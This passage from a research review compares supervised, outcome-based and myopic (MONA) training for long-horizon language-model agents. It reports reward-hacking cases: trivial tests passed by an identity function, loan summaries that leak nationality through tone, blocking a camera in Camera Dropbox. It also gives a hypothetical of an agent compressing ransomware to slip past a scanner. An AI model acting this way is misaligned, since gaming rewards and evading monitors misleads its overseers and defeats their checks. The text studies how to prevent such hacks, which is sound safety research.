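An earlier run by Yang and colleagues provides an RL-only score, which most of the software repair experiments lacked. They started from the untrained model and rewarded only complete solutions. The resulting model reached 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, never matching the SFT model's 49.4%, and scored 20.3 on the long-horizon tasks, compared with 23.6 for SFT. Subtracting the SFT scores from the RL-only scores gives a supervision penalty of about −2 points on the shorter benchmark and −3 on the longer one, so supervision would not have reduced capability at either length.

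However, the run had several handicaps besides the strict reward. It used a different set of tasks, and its critic started without any preparation. In 30 of the 58 logged updates, the critic's predictions were so poor that they added noise to the training signal. The run also didn't correct for small differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. Yang and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of the reward, and a better RL-only run might well have beaten SFT.

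Wang and Ammanabrolu compared the two kinds of reward more directly, using software repair tasks and an 8-billion-parameter model. The untrained model scored 4%. Outcome RL raised this to 4.2% when the reward was only for passing every test, and to 22% when the reward was for the share of tests passed. Wang and Ammanabrolu had only 25 test tasks, and they describe their score for software repair as the share of tests passed, which would favor the agent trained on that reward. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that outcome RL can fail on difficult tasks because the agent gets no reward to learn from. If so, a researcher could change the measured supervision penalty on long tasks just by adding partial credit.

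The algorithm also mattered on terminal tasks. With the same tasks and partial-credit reward as T1, GRPO scored 51.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after both ten and twenty updates, while PPO scored 56.2% after ten. Yang and colleagues argue that a critic becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer, because GRPO requires several attempts at every task and gives no training signal when all the attempts get the same score.

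### More turns for the same tasks

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of turns agents had for the same tasks instead of making the tasks longer. They compared models before and after outcome RL on four kinds of task. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, reads the test results and can revise the program on the next turn. BFCL tests the use of software tools, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries.

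The table gives the RL model's lead over the untrained model, in percentage points, at different shares of the full turn budget. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. The full budgets are 70 turns for FrozenLake, 24 for BFCL and 10 for the other two.

| Task and model size | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4B | −1.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 | +10.8 |
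| FrozenLake, 8B | −2.1 | +9.3 | +15.8 | +19.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | −4.8 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | −11.3 | +2.9 | +6.2 | +9.7 |
| BFCL, 4B | −0.5 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| BFCL, 8B | −1.0 | +4.3 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
| InterCode-SQL, 4B | 0.0 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +12.5 |
| InterCode-SQL, 8B | −2.8 | +5.6 | +8.1 | +8.6 |

The RL model never leads with a quarter of the turns, but it leads by 4 to 20 points with all of them. The odds ratio for success also rises, from 0.80 to 1.54, for the smaller model on DeepCoder-MT, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the change.

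The columns are turn budgets, not task lengths. An agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT task on its first turn by submitting a correct program, so the remaining turns are chances to fix a wrong one. The growing lead shows that the RL model makes better use of extra turns, which may or may not help it on tasks that need many different steps.

These figures are also limited evidence about the supervision penalty, because Zhu and colleagues compared outcome RL with no training and didn't train an SFT agent. An agent trained on good recordings might have gained just as much from the extra turns.

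Much of the dependence on budget came from training with a single budget. Zhu and colleagues tested a training variant, BudgetMix, that gave each task a random budget between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns and kept the rewards the same. On DeepCoder-MT, the smaller model went from trailing by 4.8 points to leading by 4.1 at a quarter of the turns, and its lead at the full budget rose from 10.7 to 12.9 points. So outcome RL can produce agents that do well with few turns if their training includes small budgets.

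Wang and Ammanabrolu saw a similar effect in software repair when they changed the limit on tool calls. RL's lead over the untrained model was zero with 10 calls, 14 points with 25 and 18 points with 40. The agent could also use twice as much text at the highest setting as at the lowest, so the extra calls may not explain the whole increase.

### Better recovery without better steps

To find out what had improved, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations and compared their next actions. They took half of the situations from each model's attempts and sampled 16 actions from each model in each situation. For DeepCoder-MT, they scored an action by the share of tests the submitted program passed. For FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact value of each move because the rules of the game are known.

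The RL model chose better actions than the untrained model in 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. On average, its actions were no better and perhaps slightly worse, but it completed more tasks when it had enough turns.

The RL model did better after something had gone wrong. The researchers created bad situations by making a move away from the goal in FrozenLake and by having a smaller model damage the program in DeepCoder-MT. From there, the RL model chose the better next action in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. It went on to succeed in 51.3% of attempts on FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model, and in 38.5% on DeepCoder-MT, compared with 22.9%. On BFCL, the researchers used 191 real tool-call errors instead. The RL model corrected 41.4% of them on its next action, and the untrained model corrected 27.2%.

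In the DAgger bound's terms, these results suggest that outcome RL lowered u, the harm done by each mistake, more than it lowered ε, the rate of mistakes. That would help most on long tasks, where an agent has more chances to make mistakes. If SFT lowered u less than outcome RL did, the supervision penalty would grow with task length, but the experiment had no SFT agent to test this. Recordings in which a teacher recovers from its own mistakes, like those Tao and colleagues used for software repair, might teach some of the same ability to recover.

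The DeepCoder-MT results also bear on myopic training, which would reward an agent for making each program as good as possible. As training went on, the average reward for complete attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of individual programs fell by 0.097. Myopic training would have discouraged that fall. If the weaker early programs had served a purpose, such as finding out which tests fail, it would also have prevented the agent from learning a useful strategy. But weaker programs don't seem to have been necessary for better overall results on this task, because agents trained with BudgetMix did as well at the full budget while keeping the quality of their individual programs at least level.

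Small changes at each step can still add up to very different behaviour over a long attempt. On Terminal-Bench, the untrained model assigned the RL model's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own. But when Zhu and colleagues summed the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities over each whole attempt, the RL model's successful attempts averaged about 228, which makes a typical one e²²⁸ times as likely under the RL model. The untrained model's successful attempts averaged 26. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning draws on the starting model's attempts, so it might never find some of the RL model's successful ones. The ratio exaggerates how hard they are to find, because it counts the exact wording of the agent's reasoning, and many other wordings would lead to the same actions.

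### Exact step values as rewards

FrozenLake also allowed Zhu and colleagues to test step rewards without any errors in judgement. They rewarded each move with its exact value, meaning the discounted reward the agent would eventually get if it made that move and played perfectly afterwards. With s for the current square, s′ for the next one and γ = 0.95, the value is

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)

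where the maximum is over the possible next moves a′. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 and nothing else earns a reward. If the goal is four moves away, a move towards it is worth 0.95³, or about 0.86. A move in the opposite direction means that the agent needs six moves in total, so it is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

These values already account for an action's later effects, like the advantages in Jia and colleagues' proof. An agent that always picked the highest-valued move would take a shortest route to the goal, so with enough training the myopia penalty should be zero at any task length.

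Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained with these rewards held up much better on tight budgets than agents trained only on the final result. They don't specify whether each move also received credit for the rewards of later moves. If training added up the rewards over an attempt, an agent could collect a high reward repeatedly by wandering near the goal, and might earn more that way than by finishing. The result shows that accurate step rewards can help, but without knowing how credit was assigned, it isn't a clear test of myopic training.

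GiGPO worked well on FrozenLake. It estimates the value of single steps from final results by comparing the actions that different attempts took in the same situation. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model scored 8.1 points above the untrained one after GiGPO, but 1.6 points below it after GRPO. On DeepCoder-MT, it scored about five points below the untrained model after either method. GiGPO has few comparisons to learn from in programming because two attempts at a program rarely contain the same code, whereas attempts at crossing a grid often pass through the same squares.

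Exact values aren't available for most agent tasks either. On FrozenLake and BFCL, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each proposed action from 0 to 10 before the agent carried it out. They told it to consider how much the action would help complete the task and to allow full credit for necessary intermediate steps. They concluded that even a strong judge couldn't provide consistently good step rewards, particularly on BFCL's more realistic tasks.

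## Training on far-sighted approval of single steps

Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains an agent on each step using only that step's reward. The agent's incentive to prepare for later steps comes from an overseer, who judges where each step is likely to lead. If overseers could judge this perfectly, myopic training would not reduce capability at any task length. Real overseers make mistakes, so the loss of capability depends on how those mistakes add up over a long task.

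### The update

At step t of a task with T steps, ordinary RL without a discount trains the agent to

choose aₜ to maximise r(hₜ, aₜ) + E[ rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T ]

MONA replaces the expected later rewards with the overseer's estimate, A, of how much the action helps the rest of the task:

choose aₜ to maximise r(hₜ, aₜ) + A(hₜ, aₜ)

In MONA, the agent still works through whole attempts and builds its own history. This avoids a weakness of the per-step training in *UI-S1*, where the agent saw only an expert's history. The training program then splits each attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update as if every step were a complete episode.

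In one of the experiments, an agent writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A language model scores the tests, and that score counts for a tenth as much as the share of tests the code passes. Suppose a thorough set of tests scores 0.9 and the agent's code passes 60% of it, while a trivial set scores 0.8 and the code passes all of it. Under ordinary RL, the thorough tests earn 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and the trivial ones earn 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. If the agent's test-writing is rewarded only for the language model's score, the thorough tests earn a higher reward than the trivial ones (0.09 versus 0.08).

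That narrow win depends on how the judge scores the tests. Filan pointed out that trivial tests can be correct, so a judge of correctness should score them as highly as broader ones. Lindner replied that the language model acting as judge probably also favoured broader tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. If the two sets had scored the same, myopic training would have given the agent no incentive to prefer either, and the result would have depended on the agent's existing tendencies.

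### What the overseer may look at

An overseer can put a lot of work into an approval. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets and even whole research projects. But the overseer must not base the approval on how the agent's attempt turned out, because the approval would then pass later rewards back to the earlier step.

They describe a range of options. At the safest end, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action if it would help. A less restrictive overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole attempt and bases approval on the final reward, which recreates ordinary RL. The rubric rewards in software repair, which score finished attempts, would break the rule too.

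The researchers tested a form of approval near the unsafe end of the range on a task in which the agent summarises a loan application and then decides on it from the summary alone. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model picked up the hint. Myopic training didn't prevent this hack because the approval was based on the outcome of the decision.

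This restriction also affects capability, because the most direct way to find out whether an early step helped on a long task is to see how the task ended, and MONA rules that out.

### Three environments

The two language-model environments have only two steps each, and both used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Within each environment, MONA and ordinary RL received the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether they credited a step for later rewards.

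After about 500 updates in the programming environment, the agent trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote working code for the same problem. It earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it could already solve such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn.

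In the loan environment, the researchers generated synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one −1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary RL scored higher, but its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications.

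The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of sixteen squares. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees the box there. But the agent earns a point per box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in two. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used data released by Farquhar and colleagues to calculate how often each agent did this.

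| Environment | Steps | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2 | Trivial tests, poor results on separate tests | Better tests, better results on separate tests |
| Loans | 2 | Uses nationality, scores above 0.4 | Ignores nationality, scores about 0.4 |
| Camera Dropbox | Up to 50 | Hacks in 91.5% of episodes, does the intended task in 7.7% | Hacks in 0.0%, does the intended task in 99.9% |

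Measured by performance on the intended task, the myopia penalty is negative in the programming environment and in Camera Dropbox. But the researchers designed all three environments so that ordinary RL could earn more reward by doing the wrong thing. Ordinary RL doesn't have this disadvantage when the final reward is accurate.

These experiments don't measure how much capability agents would lose on long tasks if trained with MONA. In a two-step task, only the first step can get credit from a later one. Camera Dropbox allows up to 50 steps, but pushing one box into a corner of a four-by-four grid takes far fewer. Its approval also came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which an overseer of real software work doesn't have. FrozenLake similarly used exact step values as rewards.

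Results from the loan environment hint that task length could matter. The first step's reward didn't encourage the agent to include useful facts in its summary, yet the agent decided well in the second step. Lindner thought this was because each application held only five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat them all. He told Filan he would expect performance to drop if the application were long and the summary short. An agent on a long task is closer to that case, since it can't keep everything it has read in view. Lindner thought a judge could make up for this by also rating whether the summary seemed to contain everything relevant.

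Farquhar and colleagues also tested a language task with much longer episodes, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at low prices, which training rewards only if credit passes from one auction to the next. The agents sometimes tried this and earned more, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, including the length of the episodes. The similar results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of myopia, though they show again that outcome RL can fail to benefit from long-range credit.

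### How errors in approval add up

Let Q\*(h, a) again be the value of an action followed by the best possible choices, but without a discount. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the immediate reward plus the approval always equals Q\*, an agent that picks the best-approved action performs optimally, however many steps the task has.

They also prove a result that requires less of the overseer. Suppose the overseer can predict exactly how well they would do if they took over after each possible action. The agent then does at least as well as the overseer would, because at every step it picks an action at least as good as the overseer's own choice. With accurate forecasts, MONA therefore matches or beats perfect imitation of the overseer at every task length. It may still do worse than outcome RL, which isn't limited by an overseer's abilities.

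Neither proof covers an overseer who makes mistakes, but a standard argument from RL theory does. Suppose the immediate reward plus the approval is always within e of Q\*. Let a\* be the best action and a the one with the highest rating. The true value of a\* is at most e above its rating, the true value of a is at most e below its rating, and a has the higher rating or at least an equal one. So

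Q\*(h, a\*) − Q\*(h, a) ≤ 2e

As in the proof of the DAgger bound, now replace the best choices with the best-approved ones, one step at a time. Each of the H replacements costs at most 2e, which gives

total loss ≤ 2eH

On a pass-or-fail task with e at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 at 10 steps. At 50 steps the bound is 1.0, which is uninformative because the loss on such a task can't exceed 1.0 anyway.

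The bound is a worst case. The loss reaches it only if, at every step, the agent faces two options whose values differ by 2e and the overseer ranks them wrongly. At many steps, one option is clearly better or several are equally good. An overseer who overrates every option by the same amount does no harm, because only the ranking matters. If the overseer got the order wrong at one step in ten, the expected loss over 50 steps would be at most 0.1.

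The table shows three ways the loss could grow on a task that a perfect agent always passes. In the third column, each choice lowers the remaining chance of success by 2%, as in the null hypothesis of a constant per-step deficit. In the fourth, the overseer's error is 0.001 times the number of steps left, so it is largest at the start of a long task.

| Steps | Bound with e = 0.01 | Loss if each choice costs 2% of the remaining chance | Bound if e grows with the steps remaining |
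|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Above 1 |

With a constant e, the loss grows at most in proportion to task length, because a longer task only gives the overseer more chances to make the same mistake. In the last column, the bound grows with the square of the length, so the myopia penalty could exceed what the null hypothesis predicts. Finding out which case applies to real tasks would therefore require measuring how an overseer's error changes with the number of steps remaining, which nobody seems to have done for coding or computer use.

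### Longer steps and longer credit

H is the number of judgements the overseer makes, which can be smaller than the number of commands. If an agent issues 100 commands and the overseer approves them in blocks of ten, H is 10. At e = 0.01, the bound falls from 2.0 to 0.2, provided the overseer judges a block as accurately as a single command. Training can then credit a command for its effects later in the same block, but it can also reinforce a hack that takes several commands within that block.

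Lindner advised choosing the largest step in which the model couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. He suggested letting a research agent work for about an hour and then judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. A fixed step of one hour would still require more judgements on longer tasks.

A developer can also give each action credit for rewards a few steps later and rely on approval beyond that. Farquhar and colleagues varied this distance, the optimisation horizon, from one step to 50 in Camera Dropbox. With exact approval, a horizon of one step was enough. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it began to block the camera if the horizon was too long. Without approval, an agent with a short horizon couldn't learn the task, since nothing rewarded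 the moves before the final push.

Larger grids, where both the task and the hack take more moves, needed longer horizons. This is the closest the experiments come to testing task length, and it suggests that one fixed horizon may not suit both short and long tasks. A fairly wide range of horizons worked, though. Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as an example, and he was surprised by how little the noise hurt.

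He also called random noise a fairly benign error. Random mistakes partly cancel over many judgements, whereas an overseer who always undervalues a certain kind of preparation will discourage it every time. Filan similarly said that people's mistakes are more structured than random noise.

Extending the horizon doesn't always help. In a three-step example from the paper, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, which total 91, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100, which total −91. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path. Lindner said that because of such cases, the team found no set of assumptions that they were happy with and that gave strong guarantees.

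### Approval from a learned judge

The exact approval in Camera Dropbox is the least realistic part of the experiment, and Heath, an independent researcher, tried to replace it. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The agent's reward for the move was the first classifier's probability minus the second's.

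The best agent trained with learned approval never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the agent with exact approval. The learned-approval agent trained for only 1,536 steps, while the exact-approval agent trained for about a million, so the 88-point difference does not isolate the effect of an imperfect overseer.

The absence of hacking is also hard to interpret. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block a camera first, and Heath acknowledges that the learned judge may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Most of the runs used a single random seed, so other seeds could have given different results.

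The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Heath discloses that language-model agents wrote some of the code and ran some of the experiments. He also didn't retrain the agents behind the 91.5% and 99.9% figures, so those figures confirm what the original data contain but don't independently replicate the training.

### Can overseers see far enough?

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is worth the lost capability when both the final reward is unreliable and people don't trust their own ability to spot bad steps along the way. In early 2025, they judged that developers could still detect and patch most reward hacks, and that more monitoring was the better remedy. They made an exception for any safety property so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable.

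They worry about relying on monitoring for longer because ordinary RL can train an agent to get around it. In one of their examples, an agent meant to make money discovers it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code wouldn't earn more approval, even from an overseer who had never thought of that trick.

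The main capability objection is that overseers can't foresee the results of long plans, so they'll fail to approve the early steps of good ones. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

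They reply that plans nobody can foresee are the ones to avoid. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling plan that scores well may be a discovery or a hack that exploits an error in the reward. The overseer can't tell which, so avoiding the hacks means giving up the discoveries too.

The reply explains why someone might accept the loss of capability, but it doesn't reduce that loss. It also applies to some losses better than others. For example, an overseer of a software repair may see three sensible files to open and not know which one contains the bug. Outcome RL could teach an agent over thousands of repairs which kind of file is usually worth opening first. That knowledge isn't dangerous, but a MONA agent would learn it more slowly unless the overseer already had it.

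Filan, who follows computer Go, thought overseers might do better than the example suggests. Commentators on the match found move 37 odd but soon began to make sense of it. He thought some of the opening moves that Go programs have introduced were harder to judge, because they look bad until someone plays them out for about ten moves. A typical game lasts about 200 moves. If overseers of other long tasks also need to look only a fixed distance ahead, their errors needn't grow with task length.

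Lindner relied on a different argument, that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would never have thought of it himself. He therefore expects that a myopic agent could become much better than its overseers, though he doesn't claim it would match the best that outcome RL could produce. In some experiments he also saw MONA agents explore more efficiently, because they found good first steps sooner. That would reduce the capability penalty for a fixed amount of training, although he expects good approval to be expensive to collect.

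Better foresight also brings a danger. Filan relayed an objection that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book. If the overseer correctly predicts that the book will sell well but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda, they'll approve the first step of a plan they would have rejected had they understood it. According to Filan, an overseer is safe if they don't foresee the high reward at all, or if they foresee it and understand how the agent will get it.

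Lindner agreed that this could happen, for example with a prediction market if some traders spot the hack and bet on its success. He thought it unlikely with an overseer who imagines the steps in between. The disagreement affects how much capability is lost on long tasks, because a developer who tries to reduce e by giving overseers more powerful forecasts may also bring back the hacks that MONA is meant to prevent.

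Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using approvals from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and measuring how far the trained program surpasses the one approving its moves. Lindner liked the idea but was more interested in realistic work with language models. His team had started with more complex coding environments but abandoned them because agents at the time didn't explore sensible strategies. He expected such experiments to be much easier by 2025 and said the trade-off between safety and performance was one of the questions they should answer.

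As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of MONA on multi-turn coding or computer use. The closest substitute is Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge single actions. They didn't specify whether each action also got credit for later ratings, so the experiment can't count as a test of myopic training.

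## How to design a test that would settle the question

To settle the question, researchers would have to train copies of one model by each method and test them on tasks that differ in length but not in difficulty. So far, they have done only parts of this. Lu and colleagues, for example, compared several kinds of training on the same recordings but didn't vary task length, while Zhou and colleagues varied the length but trained their agents on different data.

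### One model, several kinds of training

The researchers first choose one base model, scaffold, pool of tasks and compute budget. The budget should include the attempts that a method samples and discards. Every copy of the model should train on the same mix of task lengths, because agents in earlier experiments often failed at lengths they hadn't practised.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random the agent's choices are, can also change which model scores higher. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran DeepSWE and the model it started from ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE scored 34.4% to the starting model's 23.9% at the temperatures their developers suggest, but 19.2% to 22.3% at temperature zero. The test should therefore run each copy at several temperatures, or at the one it trained with.

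The first copy of the model imitates recordings of a teacher's successful attempts, and the second imitates its own successful attempts, sampled afresh in each round. The third is rewarded for each step of its own attempts, with no credit for later steps, and the fourth is rewarded only for the final result. The fifth receives the same step rewards as the third, but added up over the episode, so comparing the two isolates the effect of how far credit extends.

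| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher or imitating its own successes | Source of the trajectories | Cost of learning from another agent's attempts |
| Imitating its own successes or final-result reward | Mainly whether failures count against the model | Supervision penalty with on-policy data |
| Step rewards alone or summed | Reach of credit | Myopia penalty |
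| Summed step rewards or final-result reward | How often the model gets feedback | Value of the step rewards |

The step rewards can come from a task's own tests. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the tests after every turn and rewards any increase in the share that pass, much as *PROGRM* rewards progress. Opening the right file earns nothing because it doesn't make any test pass. A myopic agent trained this way would probably do badly because the reward lacks foresight, so the researchers should also try far-sighted approval from an overseer and report a myopia penalty for each source of reward. The source can matter a great deal. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's software tasks, rewards from the real tests led to a score of 22%, compared with 9.3% for rewards from tests written by GPT-4.1.

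### The discount-factor sweep

The researchers can train copies between the myopic one and the one with full credit by varying the discount factor, γ. Credit reaches roughly 1/(1 − γ) turns ahead, so γ values of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 give reaches of about 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 100 turns, and γ = 1 has no limit. If γ = 0.5 is nearly as good as γ = 1 on short tasks but much worse on long ones, the capability lost to myopic training may grow with task length. Such sweeps are rare. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, although *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the choice of γ crucial.

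The discount has to apply once per turn, not once per token. When Wang and Ammanabrolu lowered the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.99, their agent's success rate on four-step quests fell from 78% to 66%. Their formula discounts every token, so a reward 200 tokens away counts for only 13% of its value, which may explain why the drop was so large over only four steps.

The test must also exclude any score for the attempt as a whole. Ma and colleagues add such a score to the credit for every turn, so even with γ at 0, their method would still credit early turns for the final result.

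A lower γ also encourages the agent to finish in fewer turns. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful 20-turn attempt gets 38% of the final reward, and the first turn of a 40-turn attempt gets 14%. Ma and colleagues found that raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points for their small, medium and large models. With γ at 0.95, the small and medium models made shorter attempts than with ordinary outcome RL, and the losses were mostly on the medium and hard tasks. Finishing quickly can also be useful, as when *GEM* (2025) trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50 and lower values of γ pushed it towards binary search, the fastest strategy.

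A drop in performance at low γ could therefore come from haste as well as a lack of foresight. A second sweep could count rewards in full for the next k turns and ignore later ones, as Farquhar and colleagues did in Camera Dropbox. This removes the gradual discount, though an agent could still favour plans that earn reward within k turns.

### Longer tasks that are not harder

Many tasks that look long need very few turns. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguish a terminal task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations the task needs. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before choosing the next command. Renaming a function in fifty files is a lot of work but has little depth, since one script can do it.

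The researchers estimated depth by telling agents their turn limit, which ranged from 1 to 80, and recording the smallest limit at which either of two models passed. In four collections of synthetic tasks, 94% of the solved tasks passed within three turns. Depth suits the myopia penalty better than work does because it counts turns. But the estimates depend on the models used, and adding the second model lowered them for 25% of the existing tasks it tried.

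Researchers can build longer tasks by chaining short ones of known difficulty. *Marathoner* (2026), for example, joins five randomly chosen software tasks into one. Because the tasks are chosen at random, single-task scores predict the chain score if length has no effect of its own. If one agent solves 90% of single tasks and another solves 80%, they should solve 59% and 33% of five-task chains. If the second agent falls further below its prediction than the first, that would suggest the penalty grows with task length.

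But in a chain of unrelated tasks, nothing done in the first task helps with the fifth, so the test could miss much of the myopia penalty. Passing results from one task to the next solves that problem but may make the later tasks harder, as it may have done in Motwani and colleagues' mathematics chains. Researchers can measure the added difficulty by testing each altered task alone, with the correct earlier results filled in.

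The other approach is to extend a single task. To make the training tasks for T1, a program added executable steps to a task's reference solution, then changed the environment, tests and instructions to match. The short and long versions are easy to compare because they share a setting. However, the added steps may be harder than the original ones, or may add work without adding depth. Huang and colleagues' audit included tasks made by the same method.

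Their own method adds depth more reliably. A language-model agent carries out each segment in real software before writing the next, and each segment contains a problem that appears only when someone runs the commands. These problems also make the steps hard. None of six current models passed half of the 105 tasks. Here too, researchers would need to test each segment separately from a correct starting state.

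Sinha and colleagues' running-total task controls length most cleanly. But it gives the model the plan and the facts it needs, so it doesn't test planning, where foresight probably matters most.

The turn limit should rise with the number of steps in a task, because a fixed limit would constrain only the long tasks. On four-step quests, Wang and Ammanabrolu's agents solved 55% with a limit of six turns and 88% with a limit of 16.

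### A teacher without outcome training

A teacher trained with outcome RL passes on some of what it learned, so the supervised copy needs a different source of recordings. One option is to record people, but this is expensive, and the recordings usually leave out the reasoning behind each action.

Another option is to replay the reference solutions that come with synthetic tasks. The TextWorld experiment did something similar with the game's own solutions. In real software, though, the writer of a reference solution already knows what the environment contains, so the solution may never open a file to look for a bug or recover from a wrong guess. A student trained on it would then have no examples of either. If a language model wrote the solution, that model may also have had outcome training.

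Training a model to imitate its own successes avoids an outside teacher, but recent base models may already have learned from the outputs of reasoning models during pretraining. An older base model would have less of this exposure but might almost never complete a long task, leaving it with few or no successes to imitate.

No available teacher is likely to be both strong and free of outcome RL, so researchers could try to measure how much a student inherits from its teacher's outcome RL. They would choose two teachers with similar scores, one trained with outcome RL and one without, and train a separate student on the same number of recordings from each. If the student of the outcome-RL teacher does much better on long tasks, the supervision penalty measured with that teacher is probably too small. Matching the teachers' scores at every task length may be difficult, because outcome RL could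 be what makes a teacher good at long tasks.

### How many tasks the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

The two constants set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A pass-or-fail result near 50% has a variance of 0.25. A change in the gap between two methods, from short tasks to long ones, involves four success rates, so the variance is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Detecting a 10-point change then takes

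n = 7.84 × 1 / 0.1² = 784

tasks for each method at each length. Detecting a 10-point gap at a single length would take half as many.

Existing collections of long tasks are much smaller. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 tasks, and Huang and colleagues built 105. SWE-bench Pro comes close with 731, but it was not designed to vary length while holding difficulty constant. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) automates task construction, which could help produce a large enough set.

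Running both methods on the same tasks reduces the number, because some tasks are hard for both. Running each task several times reduces it further. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the paired difference at one length is then

1/12 + 1/(3K)

for K runs per task. (Miller gives the first term as 1/9, but the stated assumptions lead to 1/12.)

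| Design | Runs per task and method | Tasks to build per length | Total test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each method | 1 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| Same tasks for both | 1 | 654 | 2,616 |
| Same tasks for both | 2 | 392 | 3,136 |
| Same tasks for both | 4 | 262 | 4,192 |
| Same tasks for both | 10 | 183 | 7,320 |
| Same tasks for both | Unlimited | 131 | – |

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed, but it takes more compute and can't fully make up for having too few tasks. With 46 tasks at each length and ten runs per task, the smallest change the test could reliably detect would be about 20 points. Even unlimited runs would only lower that to 17.

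Repeated runs help most when comparing agents on one fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by their analysis, it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain.

Chains that share a link, or several extensions of one task, don't count as fully independent tasks. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the uncertainty on one reading test.

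Scores also vary between training runs. Ma and colleagues trained each RL agent three times, and the standard deviation of its score ranged from about 0.5 to 7.4 points. This variation would reduce the chance of detecting a 10-point change from 80% to about 50%, assuming a standard deviation of 3 points, three training runs per method, and unrelated errors on short and long tasks.

### What would count as an answer

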